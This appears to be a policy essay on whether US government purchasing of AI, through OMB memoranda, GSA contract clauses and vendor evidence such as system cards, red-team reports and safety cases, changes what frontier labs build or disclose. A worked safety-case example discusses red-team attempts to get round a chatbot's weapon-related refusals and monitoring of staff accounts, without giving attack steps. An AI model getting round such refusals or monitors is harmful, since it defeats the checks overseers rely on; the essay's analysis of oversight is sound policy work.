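# Does government demand for safety evidence change what AI labs do?

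## What a buyer can ask for and what counts as evidence

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments buy most of their artificial intelligence from private companies. Some of the sellers are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Others are integrators, which sell products that run on another company's model. In either case, the agency usually cannot see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own tests found. It can ask for safety evidence, meaning test results, red-team reports, descriptions of mitigations and similar records that a vendor offers to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

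Some people who work on AI policy think that a government's demands for safety evidence affect more than the individual sale. In their view, a government is a large enough customer that labs will produce good evidence if it demands it, and they may build more carefully in order to have something to show. Eventually, labs across the market would routinely write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Whether purchasing has this effect is an empirical question, and answering it starts with how a purchase works.

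### How a government buys AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes three phases of a US federal purchase. Before the award, the agency works out what it needs, studies the market and writes a solicitation, which invites vendors to bid and lists what they must supply. During the award phase, it compares offers, negotiates and picks a winner. After the award, it monitors the vendor until the contract ends.

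The force of a request for evidence depends on when the agency makes it. In a solicitation, evidence is a condition of competing, and a vendor without it can lose to one that has it. A contract clause places a lasting duty on the vendor, such as letting the agency run its own tests or giving notice before a new version goes live. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, covers both stages. An agency that has signed a contract without such a clause can still ask for evidence, but the vendor can refuse.

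A lot of AI buying skips the early steps. Agencies often order from schedules, which are catalogues of preapproved vendors and prices managed by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Ordering under an existing contract is much quicker than writing a new one, which officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO can take two years, but it limits the requirements an agency can add. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, who wanted AI to help communities plan for natural hazards, used an existing contract to meet their deadlines. They told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. Sometimes an agency doesn't ask for evidence because it didn't set out to buy AI. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not specified.

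The Defense Department can also use "other transaction agreements", which mostly fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed agreements of this kind with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. GAO had earlier found that these agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

It also matters who sells the model. In a direct sale, the agency deals with the company that trained the model and ran the tests. Anthropic agreed to such a sale in August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have its Claude model for $1 each for up to a year. At that price the lab loses almost no revenue if an agency backs out, though it may lose standing and later business. An integrator or reseller may know little more about the model than the agency does. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence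 Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on truthfulness and political neutrality in language models, acknowledges that what the agency can learn in that case depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the intermediary. The agency can try to secure that cooperation with a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers, but the developer has to accept it.

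Renewal gives the buyer a second chance to ask for evidence. Many contracts include options to extend, and OMB tells agencies to add its neutrality terms, where practicable, before they use one. By then staff may depend on the product, which makes a threat to leave less convincing. In summer 2026, FedScoop reported that the cheap introductory agreements for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were a month from expiry, with no public plan for what came next. GSA has since announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, planned to start on October 1, 2026, with a 50% discount on usage and no minimum order. Agencies can buy under it directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, so two agencies could get the same model but quite different access to the people who tested it.

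### What an outsider can check

The table orders the documents a vendor might provide by how much of each a buyer can check, from least to most.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The vendor's signed statement that it meets a requirement | That someone signed it |
| System card | A developer's published account of tests, risks and mitigations | Whether it covers the expected topics and is consistent; rarely whether the numbers are right |
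| Test results with methods | Scores, together with the questions, settings and scoring rules | The scores, by running the tests again |
| Red-team report | A record of deliberate attempts to make the system fail or cause harm | The attacks that worked, by repeating them, and how hard the testers tried |
| Third-party assessment | A check by someone who is neither vendor nor buyer | The vendor's claims, as far as the assessor's access reaches |
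| Safety case | A structured argument that ties the other evidence to a conclusion | Whether the evidence, taken together, supports the conclusion |

A completed vendor questionnaire is about as strong as evidence as a system card. The best-known example is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the coalition's reviewers mainly check whether the vendor has answered every question, and leave each government to judge whether the answers are accurate. System cards have a further limit, according to TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a commentary from a group that studies AI evaluation. The card describes a model, but the agency buys that model plus an integrator's filters, search tools and instructions, any of which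 can change how the model behaves.

Test results with methods are the first level of evidence that lets an outsider find a mistake. OMB sets roughly the right standard by telling agencies that rely on a vendor's testing to require enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable. The order of the next two rows is more debatable. A red-team report of a successful attack is very strong evidence that a weakness exists, because anyone with access can repeat the attack. A report of no successful attacks is much weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the testers had little time and few ideas.

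A buyer who learns that a third party has assessed a model still needs to know what the assessor could see, because assessments vary widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside audits of frontier labs into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months with access to several versions of a model, can switch off some of its safety filters, and see a limited amount of private information. At the next level, they work for months at least, interview staff, read internal safety documents, rerun a sample of the lab's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. Audits at these two levels can catch honest errors but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. The two highest levels aim to rule out deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible.

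The safety case is in the last row because it shows the reasoning as well as the data. That ranking holds only if someone outside the company reads it critically. Otherwise, the safety case gives the buyer no more assurance than an attestation.

### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, and several other industries where failures kill people have since done the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". "We tested the system with the best available techniques" does not qualify, since a well-tested system can still be dangerous. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds.

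Suppose a public health agency wants to give its staff a chatbot that runs on a frontier lab's model. One hazard is that the chatbot helps a user with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A safety case covering this hazard alone, loosely adapted from an example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), might go as follows.

- **Claim:** In this agency's configuration, the chatbot does not give users meaningful help toward such a weapon.
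- **Argument:** The model learned some dangerous material from its training text, and the developer cannot remove all of it. Safety therefore rests on later barriers. Training on human feedback teaches the model to refuse. Further training teaches it to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Monitoring of staff accounts catches some of what still gets through.
- **Evidence:** Refusal rates on dangerous requests that experts wrote, a red-team report on attempts to get round the refusals, and a trial in which the agency planted suspicious requests to see whether the monitors noticed.
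- **Remaining doubts:** Someone may invent a trick that the red team did not try, and one trick may defeat both kinds of training at once. A named official accepts this risk in writing or asks for more work.

The argument is the part most often missing. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning connecting the two. In the chatbot example, a 99% refusal rate means little without an explanation of why the test requests resemble what a determined person would try and why the other 1% is tolerable.

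Researchers disagree about how much a safety case for an AI model should cover. Most early work on frontier models focuses on the release decision and argues from tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think this gets the method wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of design decisions that engineers made and recorded throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where the safety case merely approves a decision already made. They attribute to the AI safety researcher Greenblatt the more sceptical view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and not write safety cases, because writing one makes people reason worse.

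This dispute matters in practice because an agency buys a model after it is finished. The agency could plausibly get a safety case about release tests during the purchase, but one that also covers training needs records that the lab must have started keeping long before. Labs have a direct reason to change how they build models only if agencies demand the fuller case early enough, or often enough, for labs to plan for it.

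Either kind of evidence is audit-ready if it is complete, dated and specific enough for an outsider to check the claims without relying on the vendor's word. For the chatbot, the file must include the exact model version, the agency's instructions and filters, the test dates, the number of requests and who wrote them, the scoring rules, and every failure as well as the average. Under a usable standard from TAIRC, a qualified reviewer who never saw the sales presentation should be able to reconstruct the decision from the written record. The file also needs a list of changes that would void it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool or a looser filter threshold can significantly change the risk even if the model stays the same, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

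### Five links that must all hold

For buyer pressure to change what a lab does, five things have to happen.

1. **The buyer asks.** The agency puts a specific request into a solicitation, a contract or a renewal.
2. **The vendor produces the evidence.** It could instead send marketing material, plead trade secrecy or decline to bid.
3. **Someone checks it.** Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed described limited access to technical experts as an obstacle. On one Veterans Affairs project, staff struggled even to set the criteria for comparing bids.
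4. **A bad answer has a cost.** The vendor loses the sale, the payment or the contract. OMB tells agencies to make its neutrality requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate a vendor who refuses to fix a violation. A poor red-team report carries no such penalty unless the agency writes one in.
5. **The change reaches other customers or the public.** This is spillover, and a lab can avoid it. Labs already make versions for particular customers, including government agencies, that may have different guardrails, as Brundage and colleagues note.

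All five must hold, which is a demanding requirement. If each held seven times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about one time in six. A failure at one of the middle steps is also hard to see from outside, because an agency that asks for evidence, receives it and never reads it looks much like a rigorous one on paper.

### When to credit the buyer

Government demand for safety evidence could change how labs build and release models, or what they disclose about them. Building and release decisions include what a model is trained to refuse, which filters are added, who can use it, and whether its release is delayed. Either outcome can change without the other, since a lab can publish a longer system card about an unchanged model, or fix a serious flaw and publish nothing. Disclosure can lead labs to build better models, because people who have to write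 out an argument sometimes find a hole in it, but an increase in disclosure isn't enough to show that this has happened.

For either outcome, three tests help to decide whether a buyer caused the change. The first is whether the change followed the demand. Dates usually settle this, but a lab that expects a requirement may act before it arrives, so applying the test strictly will miss some real effects.

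The change must also be one that would not have happened anyway. This is the hardest test, because regulators, rivals, journalists and the lab's own staff may have pushed the lab in the same direction at the same time. The best available check is usually to see whether labs that do not sell to governments made the same change, or whether the lab also made it to products it does not offer governments.

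Finally, the change must go beyond paperwork, so repackaging an existing document does not count. A change in what a lab builds must affect the model, its safeguards or the decision to release it. A change in what it discloses must give outsiders information they could not get before, such as results from a new test or the methods behind an old one.

The request for system cards in OMB's neutrality memorandum shows how the tests work. Suppose a lab gives an agency a card in early 2026, some weeks after the memorandum appeared. The timing is consistent with the memorandum having prompted the card, but OMB describes such cards as material that developers already tend to produce, so the lab would probably have written one anyway. If the card repeats what the lab had already published, nobody learns anything new from it. A rise in the number of cards in agency files after December 2025 would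 therefore be weak evidence that the government had changed what labs do.

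## The argument that government purchasing pushes developers toward safety cases

Several policy researchers have argued that governments can make AI safer through what they buy. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats purchasing as one of four ways that markets can govern AI, along with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes US cybersecurity rules as a model. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, argues in *AI Red Teaming* (2024) that independent parties should red-team high-risk systems before agencies buy them.

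These researchers mostly want vendors to provide evidence that could go into a safety case, such as red-team reports, standard disclosures and proof of sound risk management. MITRE's memo never mentions safety cases. The idea that labs would end up writing them is a further inference. It depends on a lab finding it easier to set out one argument, with its tests attached, than to answer many buyers separately about the same model.

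### From one buyer to the whole market

The argument starts with a large buyer that makes the same demand of every vendor. Schoemaker puts US federal contracts at more than $760 billion a year, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues call the US military, with its annual budget of $916 billion, the world's largest single customer. Both totals overstate the government's influence over AI labs. The military budget includes soldiers' pay, and Schoemaker counts only $3.3 billion in federal contract awards for AI in 2022, less than half a percent of the contract total.

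A serious red-team exercise takes skilled people and time, but sending the finished report to a second agency takes little effort. Once one buyer has made a lab do the work, the lab can use it to win other customers. Test results are easier to reuse this way than safety cases. A lab could reuse the part of a safety case about the model, but someone would have to write a new argument about each agency's filters, staff and users.

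The argument also requires that government demand affect the products other customers buy. Schoemaker says companies that develop new processes to meet federal requirements often extend them to their commercial business. His examples of federal suppliers include Microsoft and Google, which sell AI to both government and commercial customers.

Finally, other buyers copy the government's demand. Schoemaker credits the government's purchasing power with making the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a "de facto standard" around the world, although a free and well-written framework might have spread anyway. Private companies can also use their purchasing power this way. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to Walmart and Apple, which set rules for their suppliers on working conditions and product quality. MITRE proposes that the government publish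 red-team reports where appropriate, which would let other buyers, such as hospitals and banks, read the evidence without negotiating for it.

Buyers can also reward good evidence by paying more. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value an investment in AI with this formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

The risk-adjusted value of a purchase is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the possible returns, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes risk. RAV is the certain sum the buyer would accept in place of the gamble. Suppose an agency with a λ of 1 expects $10 million of benefit from a chatbot, with a standard deviation of $4 million. The chatbot is worth $6 million to the agency. If safety evidence halves the standard deviation, the chatbot is worth $8 million, and the vendor can charge up to $2 million more. However, Moreira Tomei and colleagues note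 that λ is low during periods of AI hype. If λ is 0.25, the same evidence adds only $500,000.

The historical examples in *AI Governance through Markets* are less convincing than its reasoning. One is NASA's Apollo programme, where strict purchasing rules are supposed to have produced technology that civilian companies later adopted. But NASA was paying companies to develop machines that nobody else wanted, while an agency that buys a chatbot usually gets something the lab has already built for other customers. Another is the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the US market. This is a regulatory requirement, so a manufacturer that needs the clearance can't sell the device to anyone without it, but a lab that fails to satisfy a government buyer can still sell to its other customers.

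### When real evidence pays

A simple decision rule, offered only as an illustration, shows how much the argument requires. Let *p* be the chance that an agency catches weak evidence and takes its business elsewhere, *S* the sales at stake, and *C* the cost of producing and disclosing real evidence. The vendor supplies real evidence when:

*p* × *S* > *C*

The numbers in the table are invented. Each agency spends $20 million a year on the lab's model, and real evidence costs the lab $6 million.

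| Situation | Chance of catching weak evidence | Sales at stake | Expected loss from weak evidence | Cost of real evidence | What the lab supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, light checks | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | $6 million | Weak evidence |
| One agency, expert checks | 40% | $20 million | $8 million | $6 million | Real evidence |
| Five agencies, one common demand, light checks | 10% each | $100 million | $10 million | $6 million | Real evidence |
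| Five agencies, five different demands, light checks | 10% each | $100 million | $10 million | $11 million | Weak evidence |

A single agency can get real evidence if it has the experts to check it. Agencies without experts can make up for this by acting together, because the lab can then spread the cost of producing the evidence over five sales. They lose that advantage if each insists on its own form and tests, which add $1 million per agency in the table.

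Agencies would gain even more from telling each other what they find. If all five leave as soon as one of them catches weak evidence, the chance that the lab loses all five customers is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The lab's expected loss rises from $10 million to $41 million, even if no agency checks more carefully.

In this rule, *S* should be the profit on the sales, which is smaller than the sales themselves. More importantly, *C* should also include any business that the lab loses by revealing bad results, so the labs whose models did worst in testing have the most reason to stay vague. A buyer can counter this by treating a missing result as a bad one, but that only works if a competitor is willing to supply the result.

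A second rule is that a buyer's demand spills over to other customers when changing the product for everyone costs less than keeping a separate government version. Suppose that adding a safeguard to the main product costs $5 million, and a separate version costs $15 million a year to build, test and support. The lab will then change the main product. But suppose the safeguard also blocks some legitimate requests, and the lab loses 1% of its $2 billion in commercial sales, or $20 million, as a result. Changing the main product now costs $25 million, so the lab builds the separate version.

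As a lab's commercial business grows, a safeguard built for government is less likely to spread to its other products if ordinary customers dislike it. A safeguard they like spreads easily, but the lab might well have added it without being asked.

### What federal sales are worth to a lab

The usual objection is that governments account for too little of a lab's revenue. The Pentagon's agreements with leading labs are capped at $200 million each. Anthropic's covers two years, according to Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). That averages at most $100 million a year, and the Pentagon isn't obliged to spend that much.

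The leverage $100 million gives a buyer depends on the lab's revenue. That sum is 10% of annual revenue for a lab that makes $1 billion a year, 2% at $5 billion and 0.2% at $50 billion. If a lab's revenue grows tenfold during such an agreement, the Pentagon's share of that revenue falls by 90%, even if the Pentagon spends the full amount.

The civilian deals of 2025 brought in almost no money. They were part of OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide agreements with technology companies. In early August, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week. Later that month, GSA announced that Google would charge less than both, at $0.47 per agency. In September, xAI agreed to charge $0.42 per agency for 18 months, which GSA advertised as its lowest price and longest term so far. According to GSA, Perplexity,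 which sells an AI research tool, agreed in November to charge $0.25 per agency for 18 months.

These prices cover a whole agency, however many people use the product. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* gives the old Claude price as $1 per user, but GSA's announcement lists it as $1 per agency. A GSA spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* said that ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost $191 per user a year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) describes the new price as "essentially no cost".

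With prices this low, the labs presumably wanted later sales and a foothold with federal staff. GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million employees, and that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. GSA could have asked for safety evidence in return for that access, but the criteria for judging offers in its *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) are mainly commercial: the best discount currently available, savings that are easy to understand, and an offer that lasts until at least September 30, 2027.

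Some of the later sales have now begun. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, still listed the offers from Google, xAI and Perplexity at their 2025 prices. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched to charging by the token, a small piece of text that labs use to measure usage. Anthropic's discount is 40% until January 2029, and OpenAI's is 50%.

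Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the agreement will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, agencies would use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at full price and pay $1.5 billion for it. Over the 26 or 27 months of the agreement, that is nearly $700 million a year, or about seven times the most that the Pentagon agreement could bring in. This calculation is rough and relies on a vendor's own estimate, and the agreement has no minimum spend. Still, it suggests that the government could have much more leverage over at least one lab in 2027 than it had when Claude cost agencies a dollar.

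But that leverage is divided among many buyers. Anthropic counts about 500 federal, state and local organisations that use Claude. An equal share of $700 million a year would be $1.4 million each, too little for most of them to bargain with alone. The total matters to a lab mainly if GSA or another central buyer makes a demand on behalf of all of them.

The strength of the objection about revenue depends on what the buyer wants. A lab that has already run its safety tests can write them up for outsiders for a small fraction of $700 million, and even the Pentagon's $100 million a year could justify the effort. Delaying a release or retraining a model could cost far more, because the lab's commercial customers are waiting too. A small share of revenue may therefore be enough to persuade a lab to provide documents, but not to change how it builds its models.

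Supporters can reply that if banks, hospitals and foreign governments adopt the same demand, their spending will be at stake as well as the government's. But this reply depends entirely on other buyers copying the demand, which is hard to do when they can't read the government's contract.

### Walking away or splitting the product

A vendor that dislikes a demand can refuse to sell. GSA plans to claim ownership of everything an AI system produces for an agency, along with the system's logs. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026), a commentary, warns that the most innovative companies might abandon GSA's contracts to protect their intellectual property.

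This threat is more believable for some demands than for others. Few labs would give up a large customer to avoid sharing a summary of refusal rates, but a demand for details of the training data might expose information worth more to the lab than the contract. An agency can make disclosure less risky for the lab by agreeing to keep sensitive material confidential, though other buyers then learn nothing from it.

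A lab can also reject one set of terms and stay in the government market. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand in early 2026 to lift two limits on military use, and still signed the expanded civilian deal in October. That dispute was about how the customer could use the model, so we can infer little from it about whether a lab would refuse to supply evidence.

Smaller vendors may have less choice. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of complying with purchasing rules can keep companies out of the market and reduce competition. This could undermine the demand for safety evidence, because an agency with only two qualified vendors left will find it hard to drop one over a poor red-team report.

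A lab can also meet the demand only in a government version of its product. Federal security rules have already had a similar effect. GSA requires cloud vendors to have, or be in the process of getting, authorization from FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services. Anthropic meets the strict "High" level with Claude for Government, a separate product that it says has "near-feature parity" with its commercial ones. But it is also seeking the lower "Moderate" level for Claude Enterprise, which it sells to businesses. This fits the decision rule, since a moderate standard should be cheaper to apply to all customers.

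The effect of a buyer's safety demand depends a lot on which part of the system the buyer wants changed. Labs can vary filters, monitoring and hosting from one customer to the next relatively easily, but training a second frontier model for a single customer would be extremely expensive. A demand that a lab can meet only through training is therefore the most likely to affect everyone who uses the model, if the lab meets it at all. Buyers also need the most leverage to get a lab to agree to such a demand.

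### Buyers who cannot or will not ask

All of this assumes that the government can ask for safety evidence and wants to, and Tillipman doubts both. She explains in a Washington Technology article, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), that agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software. Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, allows agencies to impose only requirements that are customary in the marketplace on such products. An agency can request more, but the vendor has to agree and will often want something in return.

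The rules for commercial purchases are a serious problem for the market-shaping argument. Its supporters want the government to demand evidence first and private buyers to follow, but the government is clearly within the rules only when it asks for what private buyers already get. If companies don't customarily receive a safety case with their chatbot, an agency that buys the same chatbot on commercial terms can't easily require one.

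An agency may also get AI as an upgrade to office software it already uses. The terms of the existing licence then apply, and changing them means reopening the whole agreement. Part 15 of the regulation, which covers negotiated purchases, gives agencies the most freedom to write their own terms on transparency, but Tillipman says they often avoid it for AI because it is slow. She concludes that the government is buying AI in ways that make it hard to secure adequate transparency, audit rights and protection against dependence on one vendor.

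Tillipman more broadly criticizes what she calls "regulation by contract", in which agreements between the government and individual vendors take the place of laws. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI announced amendments to its Pentagon agreement within days, in response to a public backlash rather than a formal legal review. The full agreement isn't public, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge what OpenAI agreed to and even harder for other buyers to borrow a useful clause.

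Even a buyer with the power to demand safety evidence may be in too much of a hurry to do so. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the formula above, such a buyer has a very low λ, so it will pay little for evidence and may resent the delay. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, says the government also spent eight months telling civilian agencies to speed up adoption and sort out governance later. When GSA did propose a detailed clause in March 2026, she thought it identified the right problem but went much too far. Labs have little reason to invest years of work in evidence for a customer whose demands change this quickly.

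An agency in a rush has less reason to waive a check that applies only to dangerous uses, or one that the vendor has already passed for somebody else. Schoemaker would match the amount of checking to the risk, so that an agency buying a low-risk tool doesn't have to wait for an audit. He cites estimates from a defence cybersecurity programme in which self-assessment cost a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. Neither figure includes the security work itself.

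GSA's position as central buyer could also help. The fixed terms of its schedule frustrate agencies that want more evidence than GSA asked for, but if GSA negotiated a good evidence clause, every agency that ordered under the agreement would benefit, including those too rushed to ask for one.

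## What government buyers now write into AI contracts

US federal agencies must now ask vendors for certain documents before they buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) has also had a standard contract clause that sets duties for vendors after the award. These rules mostly require documents that the large labs already write. The rules focus much more on political bias and data security than on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

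### The White House memos

OMB's memorandum M-24-18, issued in October 2024 under President Biden, encouraged but did not require agencies to obtain documentation of a vendor's red-teaming. OMB replaced the memo six months later. A new contract can take much longer than that, so few purchases can have gone from start to finish under it.

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, which replaced M-24-18, tells agencies that rely on a vendor's tests to get enough detail to reproduce them, where practicable. It also says agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product already under contract, a point OMB later repeated. But M-25-22 mostly lets each agency choose which documents to request, so the evidence an agency gets depends on what its staff think to ask for.

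M-26-04, the neutrality memorandum of December 2025, is more specific. It carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful when users ask for facts and must be politically neutral. To check this, OMB gives agencies a minimum list of items to request in every LLM solicitation and an enhanced list they can use when the planned use calls for more.

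| What the agency asks for | Status | What it could show about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Must request | Which uses the developer forbids |
| Model, system or data card | Must request | Summaries of training, known risks, mitigations and test scores |
| User guides and a way to send feedback | Must request | Very little |
| Training steps, built-in instructions and content filters | May request | What the developer set the model to refuse |
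| Use of red-teaming | May request | Whether the vendor looks for bias in this way |
| Bias tests with their methods, and scores for honesty and accuracy | May request | How reliable the answers are |
| Changes made by a seller that did not develop the model | May request | Added filters, instructions and further training |
| Model weights | Avoid requiring, where practicable | What the model can do without its safeguards |

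A frontier lab can satisfy OMB's minimum list without running any new tests. It already has a use policy, a system card and a user guide, and OMB accepts a general email inbox as the feedback channel. The system card is the only item likely to cover serious misuse, and the lab decides how much to put in it.

The enhanced list mentions red-teaming only as a way to protect against bias in the model's output. OMB also says any extra request should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles. An agency worried about weapons or cyberattacks can still ask about them under M-25-22, but M-26-04 gives it little help.

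In a footnote, OMB says agencies can use the disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, as long as the solicitation lists the relevant criteria. An agency could therefore announce that it will score the risk section of each system card and prefer vendors that explain their methods. This would give labs a commercial reason to write better cards, but the memo doesn't require agencies to do it.

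The advice on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, has little downside for most buyers, because few agencies could do anything useful with the weights and a leak would be serious. However, OMB gives weights only as an example of "sensitive technical data". A vendor could reasonably argue that a detailed red-team report also qualifies, because it explains how to get past the model's defences.

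Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves. The text largely supports her, since the bias results on the enhanced list come from the vendor's own tests and neither list requires an outside assessor. The request for methods helps a little. If a vendor tests for bias by asking matched questions about two political parties, an agency that has the questions can repeat the test. But the agency has to request the enhanced items first and then have someone with the time to check the answers.

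The memo also has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to national security systems, which include some of the most dangerous government uses of AI, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It also doesn't require agencies to apply its terms to models they get under a free, open-source licence, and it doesn't cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration.

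Unless OMB extends it, M-26-04 will expire in December 2027, about a year before OpenAI's 27-month agreement with GSA is due to end. A lab deciding today which records to keep about a model it will train in 2028 can't assume the memo will still apply when it sells that model.

### GSA's clause, from March to October

GSA's clause matters more than one in a single agency's contract because it applies across the catalogues and government-wide agreements that other agencies order from. GSA published the first draft on March 6, 2026, for possible use in its schedule contracts. It soon delayed adding the clause to those contracts and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a second draft on June 17 and issued the final clause on September 28, effective October 19.

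The table compares the three versions. The March column comes from the draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The other two columns rely mainly on a law firm's comparison published by Mondaq and on quotations from the clause in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
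| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities of any kind | Contracts in which an LLM will process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and directly receives or produces government data |
| Flow-down | The main contractor answers for every company that provides, runs or licenses the AI | Duties for four defined roles in the supply chain | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
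| Documentation | Existing documents, on request | On request, with an exception for trade secrets | On request, including methods of testing for bias |
| Incident notice | 72 hours, for confirmed or suspected security incidents | 72 hours, for incidents affecting any company that handles government data | 72 hours, for incidents affecting the LLM that may affect government data |
| "Unbiased AI" terms | Commercial efforts to make the model truthful and neutral | A duty to ensure that it is truthful and neutral | Reasonable efforts to make it accurate and objective |
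| Power to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the final clause lets the government request documentation and the vendor's methods of testing against the unbiased AI principles. The clause doesn't appear to require red-team results or a safety case, and a vendor's methods of testing for bias reveal almost nothing about whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent.

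The March draft came a little closer to requiring safety evidence. Its list of documents included system cards, known limitations and "any other information necessary" to evaluate the system's risks. A determined contracting officer could have used that last phrase to request a red-team report. However, the draft covered only "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never written such a report would not have had to write one. GSA also promised not to disclose confidential documents unless the law required it, so other buyers would not have learned from them.

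#### Notice when safeguards get weaker

The most useful safety demand in the final clause is that vendors report changes. They have seven days to tell the government about any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model's answers less accurate, FedScoop reports. Without this rule, an agency would struggle to notice such changes, because labs often adjust their filters and instructions without publishing the details. The March draft also required the notice to explain the purpose of the change and how the vendor had evaluated it. A lab that had to send such notices regularly would need to measure how each change affects safety, which is more than a static system card requires.

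The duty has two weaknesses. The vendor decides whether a change is big enough to report, and it only has to report changes. If a lab discovers in May that a model it released in January is easier to misuse than it thought, it may not have to tell anyone, because it hasn't changed the model.

The clause also requires 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the developer is retiring a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice. The March draft went further, requiring reasonable efforts to give agencies the old and new models side by side for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. Agencies could have used that time to rerun their tests.

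#### Security incidents and safety failures

The 72-hour rule covers incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A hacker copying an agency's chat logs would clearly count. If an employee persuaded the agency's chatbot to give detailed instructions for making a pathogen, that probably wouldn't count, because no data would have leaked and no system would have gone down.

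GSA also reduced duplicate reporting by letting vendors with FedRAMP authorization meet the duty with reports they already file under that programme. Those reports must contain substantially the same information and also go to the contracting officer. That seems sensible for security, but a breach report is weak evidence of how a model responds to dangerous requests.

#### Following the data instead of the developer

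The change to flow-down, the requirement that contractors pass contract terms on to their suppliers, may limit safety evidence the most. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft's requirements had to be passed down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no government contract. In the summer, Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued for a narrower rule, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause requires flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

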